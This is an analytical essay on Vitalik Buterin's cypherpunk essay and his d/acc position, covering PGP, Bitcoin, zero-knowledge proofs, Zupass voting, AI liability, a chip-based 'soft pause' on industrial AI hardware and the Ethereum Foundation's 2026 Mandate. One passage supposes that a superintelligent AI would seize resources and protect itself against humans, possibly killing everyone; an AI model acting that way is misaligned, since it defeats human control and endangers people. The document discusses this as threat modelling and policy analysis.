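# Vitalik Buterin's "Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again" and the crypto roots of d/acc

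## Buterin's 2023 essay and the cypherpunk tradition behind it

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published the essay *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again* on 28 December 2023. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record that stores data and runs programs on thousands of independent computers without a central operator. Buterin argues that its community has drifted from its early political aims towards speculation, and that new technology gives it a chance to return. The cypherpunk movement began in the early 1990s and seeks privacy and freedom through widely available cryptography rather than through law. A month before the essay, in "My techno-optimism", Buterin had set out d/acc, his position that people should selectively speed up the technologies that defend them and spread power. That earlier essay rests partly on the same values, though he discusses neither d/acc nor artificial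 intelligence in the later one.

### The cypherpunks

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, and anyone who intercepted it could read everything they sent. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman solved this problem in 1975 with public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key and a private key, and a message locked with the public key opens only with the private one. The holder of the private key can also use it to make a digital signature that no one else can make but anyone with the public key can check. In *Crypto Rebels*, a *Wired* report on the cypherpunk movement, Steven Levy (1993) traces Diffie's interest to a shared computer at MIT. Passwords protected the files there, but an administrator would have handed over the files if subpoenaed.

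In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that brought public-key cryptography to personal computers. He gave it away because he feared that the US government would outlaw such tools before they had spread. In the autumn of 1992 Eric Hughes and Tim May, a former Intel physicist, called the first meeting of the group that became the Cypherpunks. The group was active mostly on a mailing list, which by Levy's account often carried more than fifty messages a day.

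The group's best-known statement is Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, from March 1993. It defines privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively, and distinguishes it from secrecy. A clerk selling a magazine for cash doesn't need to know the buyer's name, but an electronic payment that always exposes the buyer's identity takes away the choice to withhold it. Hughes concluded that an open society needs anonymous transaction systems, and that governments and companies would not supply them out of kindness. He therefore declared that "Cypherpunks write code" and promised that they would publish it free for anyone to use. He also held that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system, and that privacy needs a social contract because one person's privacy extends only as far as others cooperate.

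The movement had serious critics from the start. Levy quotes Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who warned that systems closed to court-ordered surveillance would become sanctuaries for organised crime and terrorism. Levy thought she had a point. May conceded that the cypherpunks would lose a public vote on the matter, but he thought this made no difference because technology would bring the change about anyway.

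Bitcoin is the best-known product of this milieu. The cryptographer David Chaum had designed anonymous digital cash in the 1980s, but it needed a central server that worked like a bank. In 1997 Adam Back, a cypherpunk, released hashcash, which made a computer perform a measurable amount of work before it could send an email. In 2008 the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto used the same kind of work to secure a shared ledger. Computers compete to add the next block of transactions and the winner receives new coins, which gives participants a financial reason to keep the record accurate and stop anyone from spending the same coin twice. The ledger identifies coin holders only by their public keys. Juan Benet (2025), in *How to be cypherpunk*, a talk at an Ethereum congress in Buenos Aires, counts Nakamoto among the latecomers to the Cypherpunks list. The connection is somewhat looser than that, because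 Nakamoto discussed the design on a separate cryptography list with many of the same members and took most of the design's components from academic papers.

By 2013 May's confidence looked misplaced. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2013) observed that the activists had beaten the government's restrictions on cryptography, but digital privacy had still got worse. Encryption had succeeded where everyone involved wanted it, as in online card payments, but had done much less where one party gained from watching another. Narayanan attributed the failure of the grander vision mainly to a lack of demand. Democratic governments rule more or less by consent, he argued, so few of their citizens want tools that would upset the balance of power. He also thought Bitcoin had so far had essentially no effect on society.

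### Ethereum, rollups and zero-knowledge proofs

Buterin, born in Russia in 1994 and raised in Canada, came across Bitcoin in 2011 and co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* the following year. According to *History of Ethereum*, a page on the network's own website, he conceived Ethereum in late 2013, seven others joined him as co-founders, and the network launched on 30 July 2015. Bitcoin's ledger mainly records payments, while Ethereum's also holds programs called smart contracts. Every computer, or "node", in the network runs these programs in the same way, so no single operator can alter their results or switch them off. The non-profit Ethereum Foundation funds research and development but does not control the network.

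This design is expensive because thousands of nodes store the same data and repeat the same work. Users pay a fee for each transaction, and the fee rises when they submit more transactions than the chain has room for.

A rollup lowers the cost by processing many transactions away from the main chain and posting a compressed result to it, so that many users share the price of one entry. Rollups are the main kind of "layer 2", a network that runs on top of Ethereum. *What is Ethereum?*, another page on the project's website, puts the average fee on some of these networks at less than a cent. To guard against false results, some rollups allow a period in which anyone can challenge a result, while others attach a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct.

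Such a proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else. IEEE's *Zero Knowledge Proof* traces the formal idea to a 1985 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff. A valid system must ensure that an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds (completeness), a cheat with a false statement almost never does (soundness), and the verifier learns only that the statement holds (zero knowledge). Many modern proofs are also succinct, meaning that checking one takes far less time than repeating the computation behind it. Fortune (2023) gives the example of an auditor who confirms that a tax return is right without seeing the data or redoing the sums. Rollups mostly use these proofs because they are quick to check, while privacy tools use them to conceal data.

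### The shared hard drive and the rise in fees

Buterin opens with a memory of Berlin in 2013, when about a dozen shops in one part of Kreuzberg accepted Bitcoin. Developers and political activists met at a bar called Room 77, where people used the currency as part of daily life and argued about its political meaning. He takes this as a sign that the field was meant to create a freer and more open society and economy whose technical and social parts fit together.

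"Web3", a term coined by Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, carried a similar ambition, and Buterin explains it through the history of free software. When that movement began in the 1980s, programs ran on the user's own computer and kept their files there, so anyone who could inspect and change the code had full control. Most important work is now collaborative and passes through a company's server. The company can read the data, change the rules or expel the user, even if all of the application's code is public. Open code is therefore no longer enough, and people also need a place to keep shared data that isn't owned by any company. Buterin calls Ethereum, together with related systems for messaging and file storage, a "public decentralized shared hard drive". This is a simplification, because Ethereum itself suits small records that many people must agree on, such as who owns a name, while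 large files belong on companion systems such as Swarm and IPFS.

According to Buterin, this vision began to fade in about 2017. The only non-financial application he could name in large-scale use on Ethereum was the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives addresses readable names. People in many countries saved and sent money in cryptocurrency, but often by centralised means, either within exchange accounts or with the dollar-linked token USDT on Tron, a rival chain.

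Buterin blames transaction fees above all. When a transaction costs a tenth of a cent, or even ten cents, developers can imagine putting all kinds of things on a blockchain. At the peaks of the market, fees went above $100, which gamblers will pay but a person who wants to post a message or cast a vote will not. Gamblers grow even more willing to pay as rising coin prices make them richer. Once they are the largest group of users, they shape the public's view of the field and its internal culture.

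The mechanism is plausible, but Buterin draws on his own experience of the period and gives no usage data. *What is Ethereum?*, on Ethereum's website, treats the same fees more favorably, as a reflection of the network's strength. Narayanan's 2013 explanation, that most people have little wish for tools that bypass companies and governments, competes more directly with Buterin's. If Narayanan is right, non-financial uses would stay small on a cheap chain too, so the later fall in fees offers a test of Buterin's diagnosis.

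Five technical developments persuaded Buterin in 2023 that a return to cypherpunk values was possible. Working rollups had begun to appear. New privacy tools, among them Railway and Nocturne, were emerging after regulators' crackdown on Tornado Cash, a service that mixed users' funds to hide where they came from. Account abstraction, which lets a program with flexible rules control a wallet in place of a single key, was starting to spread. Light clients were also arriving. They let a phone or laptop verify the chain without storing all of it, so users do not have to trust a company's server. Zero-knowledge proofs, which he had thought were decades away, were nearly usable in consumer applications.

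### Seven values, and the one that is missing

Buterin then lists the values he wants at least part of Ethereum's ecosystem to live by. He notes that other communities, including some with no interest in blockchains, hold many of them too.

- Open global participation: anyone in the world can use, observe or develop the system, on as equal a footing as possible and without asking permission.
- Decentralisation: an application depends as little as possible on any one actor, and keeps working even if its core developers disappear forever.
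- Censorship resistance: no central actor has the power to stop a given user or application from operating. Concerns about bad actors belong at higher layers, above the base system.
- Auditability: anyone can check that an application's logic and operation match what its developers claim, for instance by running a full node.
- Credible neutrality: the base layer is neutral, and people can see that it is neutral without already trusting the developers.
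- Building tools, not empires: a product does its task and works with other products, where an "empire" would trap the user inside a walled garden.
- Cooperative mindset: projects that compete still share software libraries, research, security work and community building.

The technology doesn't force anyone to respect these values. A company can sell a "layer 2" whose security depends on a few key-holders and have no plan to change that. A seller of digital collectibles can keep the pictures on an ordinary website, so they disappear if the site shuts down. Buterin warns that if enough projects compromise in these ways, they will recreate the existing web with extra steps.

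Buterin's list of seven leaves out privacy, which is odd in an essay with this title. Hughes started from privacy and argued that it required open code and dispersed systems. Buterin's list describes a system open to everyone and controlled by no one, and a ledger that shows everyone every payment could satisfy all of it. Auditability works against privacy, since the simplest way to let anyone check a system is to publish everything in it.

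Yet Buterin's technical programme depends on privacy almost throughout. Privacy tools and zero-knowledge proofs are two of the five developments, and the future he sketches includes payment addresses that outsiders cannot link to a person, anonymous voting, and Privacy Pools, a design for private payments that shuts out known bad actors. Zero-knowledge proofs make the combination workable because they let people check a claim without seeing the data behind it. Buterin argues that they remove a false choice between risky anonymity and safety that requires everyone to hand over identity documents.

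Buterin's example is Zupass, a system built at Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro in the spring of 2023. Residents used it to get into events and to vote in online polls on a system called Zupoll. Zupass let people prove that they were residents without revealing who they were, and each resident could have only one randomly generated identity per poll. Buterin does not go into the mathematics, but schemes of this kind usually work as follows, in simplified form.

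1. The resident's phone picks a long random secret, *s*, and computes *c* = H(*s*). H is a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The organisers confirm that the person is a resident and add *c* to a public list. They never see *s*.
2. A poll opens with its own identifier, *p*. The phone computes a code, *n* = H(*s*, *p*), which always comes out the same for that resident in that poll.
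3. The phone produces a zero-knowledge proof of one statement: it holds a secret whose hash is somewhere on the list, and *n* comes from that same secret and this poll. The proof gives away neither the secret nor the position on the list.
4. The phone sends the vote, the code and the proof. The polling system checks the proof and looks for *n* among the codes that it has already received. If *n* is new, the vote counts. If *n* is there already, the resident has voted before, and the system rejects the second attempt.

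The next poll has a different *p*, and therefore a different *n*, so nobody can connect the two votes. The cypherpunks had wanted something very similar. Levy reports a discussion of how a police officer could confirm that a driver holds a licence without learning the driver's name.

The proof shows that a voter is on the list but cannot show that the organisers compiled the list honestly, so they could add invented residents and vote on their behalf. A resident can also lend or sell the secret. Voters are anonymous only among the people on the list, so a small community gives them less privacy than a large one. Buterin calls Zupass highly successful. He reports that residents used it for polls on politically controversial and very personal subjects, and that the Devconnect conference adopted it for tickets later that year, but he does not say how many people voted.

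### Security without a protector, keys without PGP, and the social layer

Buterin also argues that security methods that survive the dangers of cryptocurrency could spread to the wider world. Attackers regularly break into smart contracts and wallets, exchanges collapse, and automated traders exploit ordinary users and then one another. Developers cannot ignore safety because so much money is at stake. Elsewhere on the internet, people facing such threats rely on a trusted company or government. Buterin holds that cryptocurrency's ideology and structure rule this out, so its developers have to find methods that work in an open system. They have strong tools for this, including zero-knowledge proofs and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires).

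The reasoning gives developers a reason to build open methods and a place to test them. It does not show that those methods will be good enough, since they could fail even if there are no alternatives. The premise that central protection is unavailable is also too strong. Many users rely on exchanges to look after their coins, as Buterin complains. In 2016, an attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $60 million, from a smart-contract fund called The DAO. Most of the community agreed to change the chain's history and return the money, so the rescue depended on a collective decision, not a cryptographic defence.

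Buterin's second piece of evidence is PGP. Its supporters spent decades trying to give everyone cryptographic keys for signing and encrypting email, and in his judgement they largely failed. Millions of people then got a public key by owning cryptocurrency, and they can use those keys for other purposes, including encrypted email.

Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2*, independently supports Buterin's view that PGP failed to catch on, but explains the failure differently. He cites a 1999 study which found PGP essentially unusable for most people, and argues that ordinary consumers will never adopt such tools unless key handling becomes completely invisible. Buterin's explanation is that PGP offered people no reward, a problem that money solves. But if people ignored PGP because keys are hard to look after, money makes matters worse, because a lost key now costs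 the owner their savings. People then have good reason to leave their coins with an exchange that holds the keys for them, which is the behaviour Buterin describes in his diagnosis. His answer is the programmable wallet, which can let chosen guardians restore access after a loss. He writes that he already trusts this kind of recovery more than the centralised kind.

"Failed" is also accurate only in the narrow sense that encrypted email did not reach mass adoption among people who keep their own keys. Zimmermann (2021) recalls in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that US authorities investigated him for letting the program spread abroad, dropped the case in early 1996, and gave up their export restrictions in 2000. He is not a neutral judge of PGP's part in what followed, but strong cryptography is now clearly established in browsers, banking applications and disk encryption. Most of these products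 manage the keys without the user noticing.

Money has also helped the cause by paying for research. Buterin contrasts chronically underfunded decentralisation projects outside the blockchain world with blockchain companies that raise $50 million in a single round. Benet, who has built several such projects and so has a stake in the claim, credits Ethereum and the privacy-focused currency Zcash with funding much of the work on zero-knowledge proofs.

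Buterin, however, identifies several places where financial incentives fall short. Ethereum pays people to confirm transactions and lock up ether as a security deposit, which is called staking, and he estimates that this secures the network with $20 billion. The protocol can reward stakers for staying online, but rewarding them for being numerous and independent is much harder because one large operator can pose as several small ones. Financial applications often start out cooperative and open source but stop being either as they grow. Several parts of the shared hard drive have no workable business model.

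Buterin looks to what he calls the social layer to fill these gaps, meaning the community's norms and its willingness to enforce them. This is close to Hughes's social contract, but Buterin also worries that a community its members find warm can feel oppressive to outsiders, and he does not want "Ethereum alignment" to become a new political correctness. Firm norms of neutrality, open source and censorship resistance are meant to guard against that. He names no body to enforce them, and expects a collection of techniques to emerge through trial and error. His examples are grant programmes such as Gitcoin and Optimism's retroactive funding, which pay developers for useful work that no customer will buy. He describes both as still in their infancy.

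## How Buterin's position on AI draws on the same values

Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* in reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who a month earlier had called for faster technological progress driven by markets. The essay, published on 27 November 2023, is about 10,000 words long by Fortune's count and covers much more than blockchains. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he holds that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that AI calls for caution that other technologies do not.

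### Large benefits, one exception and few trusted rescuers

Buterin begins with a chart of life expectancy. It dips during the world wars and the Great Leap Forward, but the century's gains from food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade does great harm. He also argues that progress doesn't automatically correct the damage it causes. People have to steer it toward solutions, because the pursuit of profit alone won't lead there. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of public concern drew engineers and money to them.

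Buterin treats AI as an exception because he regards it as a new kind of mind, which may overtake people's abilities and displace them as the planet's dominant species. A superintelligent system might kill everyone, because gathering resources and protecting itself would help it achieve almost any goal, and humans would be in the way of both. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of this at 5 to 10 percent on average. Even if humans survived, the outcome might be disappointing. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligence they would like to live in, most named Iain Banks's Culture novels, where the machines make every important decision and, in his view, humans live like pets.

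His other fear, which is close to the cypherpunks', is that AI could help a few people control many. Rulers of large empires could never watch everyone, and they depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Automated surveillance and robot armies would remove both limits. He notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and that a political elite of the same size might use similar methods to control a country.

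This makes him wary of the usual remedies, such as having a single multinational consortium build the most advanced AI, or a "pivotal act", in which one AI intervenes once to leave the world safer and people still in charge. Buterin objects that far too many such plans give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hope that they use it well. His example was OpenAI's board of five, which had just tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, based on information it would not disclose, and failed when employees threatened to resign en masse. The episode supports his complaint about secrecy, but it is weaker evidence that small bodies become too powerful, since the board could not enforce its decision.

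Buterin also polled people online about whether, if AI had to be restricted, they would rather let one body monopolise it with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran the poll on three platforms for each of three possible monopolists: a company, a government and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. He admits that the samples were small but thinks the uniform result makes up for it. Uniformity helps rule out random error, but all nine polls could share the same bias, because the voters were presumably people who follow him or came across his posts. The polls are good evidence that his own audience distrusts an AI monopoly, but weak evidence about the general public. Buterin nevertheless uses them to suggest that an outright ban on the most advanced research, with compulsory open source for whatever remains legal,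 might be more popular than licensing schemes, which meet resistance because they seem to hand AI to a few firms.

### Why easier defence supports freedom

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, a play on e/acc, the movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Under d/acc, people would still build quickly but favour technologies that make defence easier than attack and that work without a powerful central authority.

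Buterin uses geography to connect defence to freedom. Switzerland leaves great power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He attributes its survival to good political strategy and to mountains that make invasion difficult. The anarchist societies of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, kept their independence in similar terrain, while the opposite kind of government arose on the open Eurasian steppe. People who can easily protect themselves have less need for a strong ruler and less reason to police one another. If computers are secure, governments need not pursue every hacker, and if vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to hunt down the people who spread a disease.

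Encryption fits this pattern better than mountains do, since an ordinary phone can encrypt a message that no government can practically decrypt. The historical cases are few, and Buterin picked them to illustrate the point. Defensive technology can also protect tyrants, as when castles helped feudal lords dominate the people living nearby. Buterin (2025) accepts this in *d/acc: one year later*, a follow-up published on 5 January, where he says he wants the Swiss kind of defence and not that of medieval lords. His programme therefore aims both to make defence easier and to ensure that ordinary people hold the means of defence.

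Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains. Two concern the physical world, one at large scale and one at microscopic scale. The other two concern information, and he distinguishes them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Domain | Threat | Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, disasters and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of essentials, settlements on other planets |
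| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filtering, early detection, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks with an obvious culprit, such as theft from a digital wallet | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, blockchains, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Informational | Harms whose culprit people dispute, such as misinformation | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

Community Notes attaches corrections to posts on Twitter (now X) when users from across the political spectrum approve the corrections. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices serve as estimates of probability. Buterin concedes that "defence" is a strained label for some of the information tools, which mainly help well-meaning people agree.

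### What he took from crypto

Buterin presents blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs as working models of d/acc in the cyber domain. He already describes blockchains here as a "shared hard drive". A blockchain can also make spam and fake accounts expensive, even for people who don't want to reveal who they are. A zero-knowledge proof could let the holder of a digital passport show that they are a unique citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are. His practical example is Zupass, which had hundreds of users at Zuzalu and thousands at Devconnect.

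Buterin values these tools because they give a community security without a gatekeeper that decides who is trustworthy or shuts out whole countries as a precaution. They apply the cypherpunk idea of selective disclosure to defence. The passport example is less decentralised than it looks, though. The proof hides the citizen's identity from the website, but a government still decides who gets a passport, and people without one cannot produce the proof.

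Buterin cites the survival of cryptocurrency as evidence that strong cyber defence is possible. Anyone who could break into users' wallets could steal hundreds of billions of dollars anonymously, yet most of the money has stayed safe for over a decade. This shows how well people can guard secret keys, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals or power grids, which run old software and can't switch systems as easily as a user can switch wallets.

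Two further lessons come from running Ethereum's institutions, both about failure or the threat of it. The first concerns Gitcoin's grants, which use quadratic funding. Organisers take the square root of each donation, add the roots and square the total. A hundred people who give $1 each earn a project (100 × √1)² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from a matching fund, while one person who gives $100 earns it only (√100)² = $100. (The fund is limited, so organisers scale the payments down.) The formula rewards broad support but doesn't account for people who think a project does harm.

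That gap became a dispute in the fourth round, in early 2020, when Twitter influencers were among the top earners. Buterin asked in his review of the round, which HackerNoon republished, whether tweeting is a public good or a public bad. He proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project. In *Negative votes in quadratic funding*, he describes this as a natural extension of quadratic voting, in which a person can buy *n* votes for or against a candidate at a cost of *n*². In the simplest version, the square root of each opponent's payment is subtracted before the total is squared, so twenty opponents paying $1 each would cut the funding of the project above to (100 − 20)² = $6,400.

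Gitcoin tried negative contributions in its fifth round, and by Buterin's account "lots of people hated it". According to his review of that round, one disputed influencer's income fell from $13,813 to $5,350. The drop can't confidently be attributed to negative contributions, because the field changed greatly and none of the three leading technical projects had been in the previous top ten. Buterin concluded from the reaction that groups without a leader find it much harder to punish harm than to reward good work, and that attempts to punish can slide into mob justice. This is one reason he likes defensive technology, which protects people without requiring everyone to agree on whom to punish. The experiment shows that one such scheme was unpopular in one community, but not that it allocated money badly.

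The second lesson comes from Prysm, one of several programs, or clients, that Ethereum's nodes can run. Variety matters because a bug in a client used by more than two thirds of the network could lead the network to finalise a false record. Edgington (2026), in *Part 2: Technical Overview*, puts Prysm's share at 68.1% of validators, the computers that stake ether and confirm blocks, on 12 January 2022. Buterin reports that Prysm's share fell from above 70% to under 45%. He attributes the fall to deliberate, coordinated effort, since the market would not have caused it automatically.

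Buterin uses this to question "polytheistic AI", the proposal that many companies should build many AIs so that none can dominate. A cooperative community had to work hard to keep a few free programs in balance, so he doubts that rival AIs would stay balanced on their own. The AIs could also improve themselves, so a small lead might grow quickly, and nobody could restore the balance once they surpassed humans.

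Later figures make the success look weaker and add to the doubt. Lido, a large staking service, reports that another client, Lighthouse, held 50.95% of the network in the last quarter of 2025, about five percentage points more than a year before. Prysm then had an outage around Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade. One reader of *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, a study of the validators that use one relay service, noted that few of these validators changed clients afterwards. Ethereum's users had reduced the dominance of one program and then moved towards another, even though they had little to lose by switching. Companies and governments that compete over AI have far more to lose by giving up a lead.

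### What he took from elsewhere

The general principle behind d/acc is older than the name. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, call it differential technology development. They argue that people should speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones, so that the safeguards arrive first. Buterin cites a 2022 account by Oxford researchers and tells effective altruists that d/acc is a rebranding of their idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Because of that emphasis, a supporter of d/acc would see a central authority that licensed all research as a danger in itself, while a planner who cared only about the order of inventions could accept one.

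Both versions need someone to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. Buterin admits that this is difficult in borderline cases, as with nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and that a technology's role can change over time. He compares the problem to the disputed meaning of "freedom", which remains a useful principle even though people disagree about how it applies to taxes. The comparison is fair for general guidance, but a funder or regulator still has to decide each of those cases.

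Crypto funded biodefence work through a large accidental windfall of Shiba Inu coins, which paid for two organisations in 2021, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief first responded to Covid and then built up medical research in India. Balvi funds work on air filtering, cheap tests, vaccines and far-ultraviolet light that disinfects the air, and it requires its projects to be open source. Buterin hopes people will eventually be able to detect a pandemic and have a locally made vaccine or similar protection within a month, without compulsory measures. The science doesn't depend on blockchains, but the emphasis on openness and avoiding coercion also appears in his cypherpunk essay.

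The four domains leave open what people should do about superintelligence itself. Buterin thinks that some small group will eventually build it unless a world government watches every computer, and that people who only give it orders will not stay in charge for long. He compares them to an eight-year-old who legally owns a clever adult. He prefers that people merge with the machines in stages. Developers would first build AI tools that work with a person continuously, as an image editor can, instead of taking one instruction and doing the rest. Brain-computer interfaces would then cut the delay between human and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and changes to the brain or uploaded minds might follow.

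Buterin recognises that a device that reads and writes thoughts is dangerous, so he wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work instead of closed companies. But his own reasoning raises a problem for merging humans with AI. He rejects a future in which humans simply command AI because competitors who gave machines more freedom would win. A rival who removed the human half of a merged mind might win in the same way, unless the human half added something the machine lacked.

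### Liability before bans

By the time of the follow-up, d/acc had become a small movement. The Ethereum conference Devcon included a day of talks on it in November 2024, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, reports that the essay inspired the company builder Entrepreneur First to start a programme for defensive start-ups. Buterin now explicitly linked d/acc to his earlier work, saying that it extends crypto's values of decentralisation, censorship resistance and an open global society to other technology.

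Buterin also accepted a criticism from AI safety researchers that powerful AI might arrive before the defences were ready. This raised the question of what rules he would support if the danger were only about five years away. He thought ordinary regulation was too closely tied to current technology. For example, California's SB-1047 bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million. Governments would probably also exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

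Buterin's first choice is liability, under which people who cause harm with AI can be sued for it. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. If users had to pay for damage, they would prefer tools that follow their intentions closely over systems that act alone, and developers would have less reason to close their code or demand identity documents. Some users could not pay for a disaster, so he would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and to developers. He describes this as a tax on control, which falls more heavily on companies that keep control of their product. His most unusual proposal would extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, for instance by hacking it. A firm with badly secured servers would share the cost of an attack launched from them, which would give companies everywhere a reason to invest in defence.

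Open-source models are a weak point because developers cannot supervise how they are used after release. Buterin thinks this is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. User liability also conflicts with the anonymity that cypherpunks prized, because a court cannot fine someone nobody can identify. Buterin answers that an AI company's average customer is substantial enough to sue, so the company would still want to sell safe products. That may work for ordinary accidents, but it gives little protection against a catastrophe so large that no defendant could pay for the damage or no court survived to hear the case.

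### The soft pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a global "soft pause" button on industrial-scale hardware (quoted in Bitcoinist). It would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He argues that a year of wartime effort can achieve as much as a century of complacency, so even a short delay would be valuable. Governments could enforce the pause by registering hardware and checking its location, but Buterin prefers a cryptographic method.

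Manufacturers would fit each new industrial AI machine with a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Any one of them could stop the machines by withholding its signature.

The signatures would not refer to any particular device. For example, the three bodies might sign a message that approves a given week and names no machine or owner, so the same three signatures would unlock every chip. The bodies could still sign in secret and give the signatures only to a favoured army. To close this loophole, Buterin suggests that the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. Anyone could then copy the signatures, so the bodies could not approve one machine without approving all the others.

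A cypherpunk would object that Buterin proposes to build a shutdown switch into the world's most powerful computers, when Hughes valued dispersed systems because nobody can shut them down. The cypherpunks campaigned against an earlier proposal to build outside control into hardware, the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and two government agencies would hold the keys.

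Buterin replies that the switch could do little. Clipper would have let officials listen to a person of their choice, whereas the soft pause would expose nobody's data and could not single anyone out, so a government could not use it to silence a critic or to exempt its own military. The scheme would exclude consumer hardware, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to laptops. He says the switch would put little burden on developers until an emergency. He contrasts a pause that would apply to everyone equally with the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win a decisive lead in AI and then force limits on China.

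The soft pause is best understood as an exception to cypherpunk principles that Buterin limits with cypherpunk tools. The design satisfies credible neutrality, since the rule is the same for everyone. It also meets the literal wording of censorship resistance in his cypherpunk essay, which says that no central actor should be able to stop "a given" user or application. It fits the spirit of that principle less well, because each of the three bodies would hold a veto over everyone and could threaten to use it to win concessions on something else. Neutrality would also depend on the chip's makers, who might secretly build some machines without the lock. Buterin relies on random inspections to catch this. The decision to pause is also a collective judgement about harm, and after Gitcoin's experiment he thought that leaderless groups handle such judgements badly. He responds by giving the decision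 to three institutions, but he does not name them or explain who would hold them to account.

Buterin has kept to this position since. When US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a halt to the construction of large AI data centres in December 2025, Buterin answered that the world should instead develop the ability to make a cut of that size later. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), he also wanted to treat very large clusters differently from consumer hardware. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin rejected the writer Scott Alexander's "plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause near the dangerous point and use their lead to make AI safe. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he fears that if several laboratories adopted the plan, each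 would see the others as a threat and an arms race would follow.

Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause temporary stopgaps. He expects that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, where a switch on industrial machines couldn't stop it, so people would have to use the time gained to build stronger defences. The switch would also take years to become useful, because it works only in machines built with the chip. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more gradual slowdown that needs no special hardware. AI companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.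 Their scheme could start sooner than Buterin's, but it relies on auditors and company records, while his would rely on a lock that applies to every machine at once.

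## Ethereum's dispute over principles and adoption

Buterin's 2023 essay was a personal appeal, but by March 2026 the Ethereum Foundation had made similar ideas official policy. Several of Ethereum's best-known commercial supporters accused the foundation of turning away from the banks and payment companies that might secure the network's future.

### From manifesto to Mandate

In 2024 the security researcher Pascal Caversaccio, who publishes as pcaversaccio, wrote *The Ethereum Cypherpunk Manifesto*, modeled on Hughes's manifesto. Its three core principles are privacy, security and censorship resistance. Caversaccio included privacy, which Buterin had left off his list of values, and put it first, but noted that the order implied no ranking. Kurt Pan reprinted the manifesto with a Chinese translation as *以太坊密碼龐克宣言* in 2025.

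The revival began on a small scale. At the Devcon conference in November 2024, Buergel (2024) proposed in *Cypherpunk is slow, not hyper-financialized and unlike Twitter* that Ethereum add blocks more slowly, partly because networks that hide who sent a message need time to work. Activists held an Ethereum Cypherpunk Congress alongside the conference. Web3Privacy Now's event page, *Ethereum Cypherpunk Congress by W3PN @ Devcon 7*, lists 80 people as going. A year later, Benet gave a keynote at a second congress in Buenos Aires. By then the Foundation had appointed a coordinator for its privacy work and published a formal commitment to privacy, both in October 2025, according to its announcement archive, *Organizational*.

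On 13 March 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026) published its Mandate, a 38-page statement of principles intended mainly for its own staff. The central idea is self-sovereignty, which means that users have the final say over their own identities, assets, data and software agents. To protect it, the Foundation treats four properties as non-negotiable, under the acronym CROPS:

- Censorship resistance: nobody can selectively exclude valid use or gain lasting, uncontested control of a critical mechanism. The Foundation's work must contain no kill switches.
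- Open source: anyone can inspect and copy the code, and projects that the Foundation supports must promise to keep their open licences.
- Privacy: systems expose no more of a user's data than necessary, and users choose what to disclose.
- Security: things do what they claim to do, "no more and no less", and are simple enough for many people to check. The community should not override the protocol's guarantees "lightly", a word that leaves room for another rescue like The DAO's.

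The Foundation calls these properties an indivisible whole, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose one team proposes to send users' transactions through a private network of trusted partners and promises to open it later, while another proposes a system that anyone can join from the start but that may take longer to build. The Foundation would back the open system, because it distrusts promises to decentralise later.

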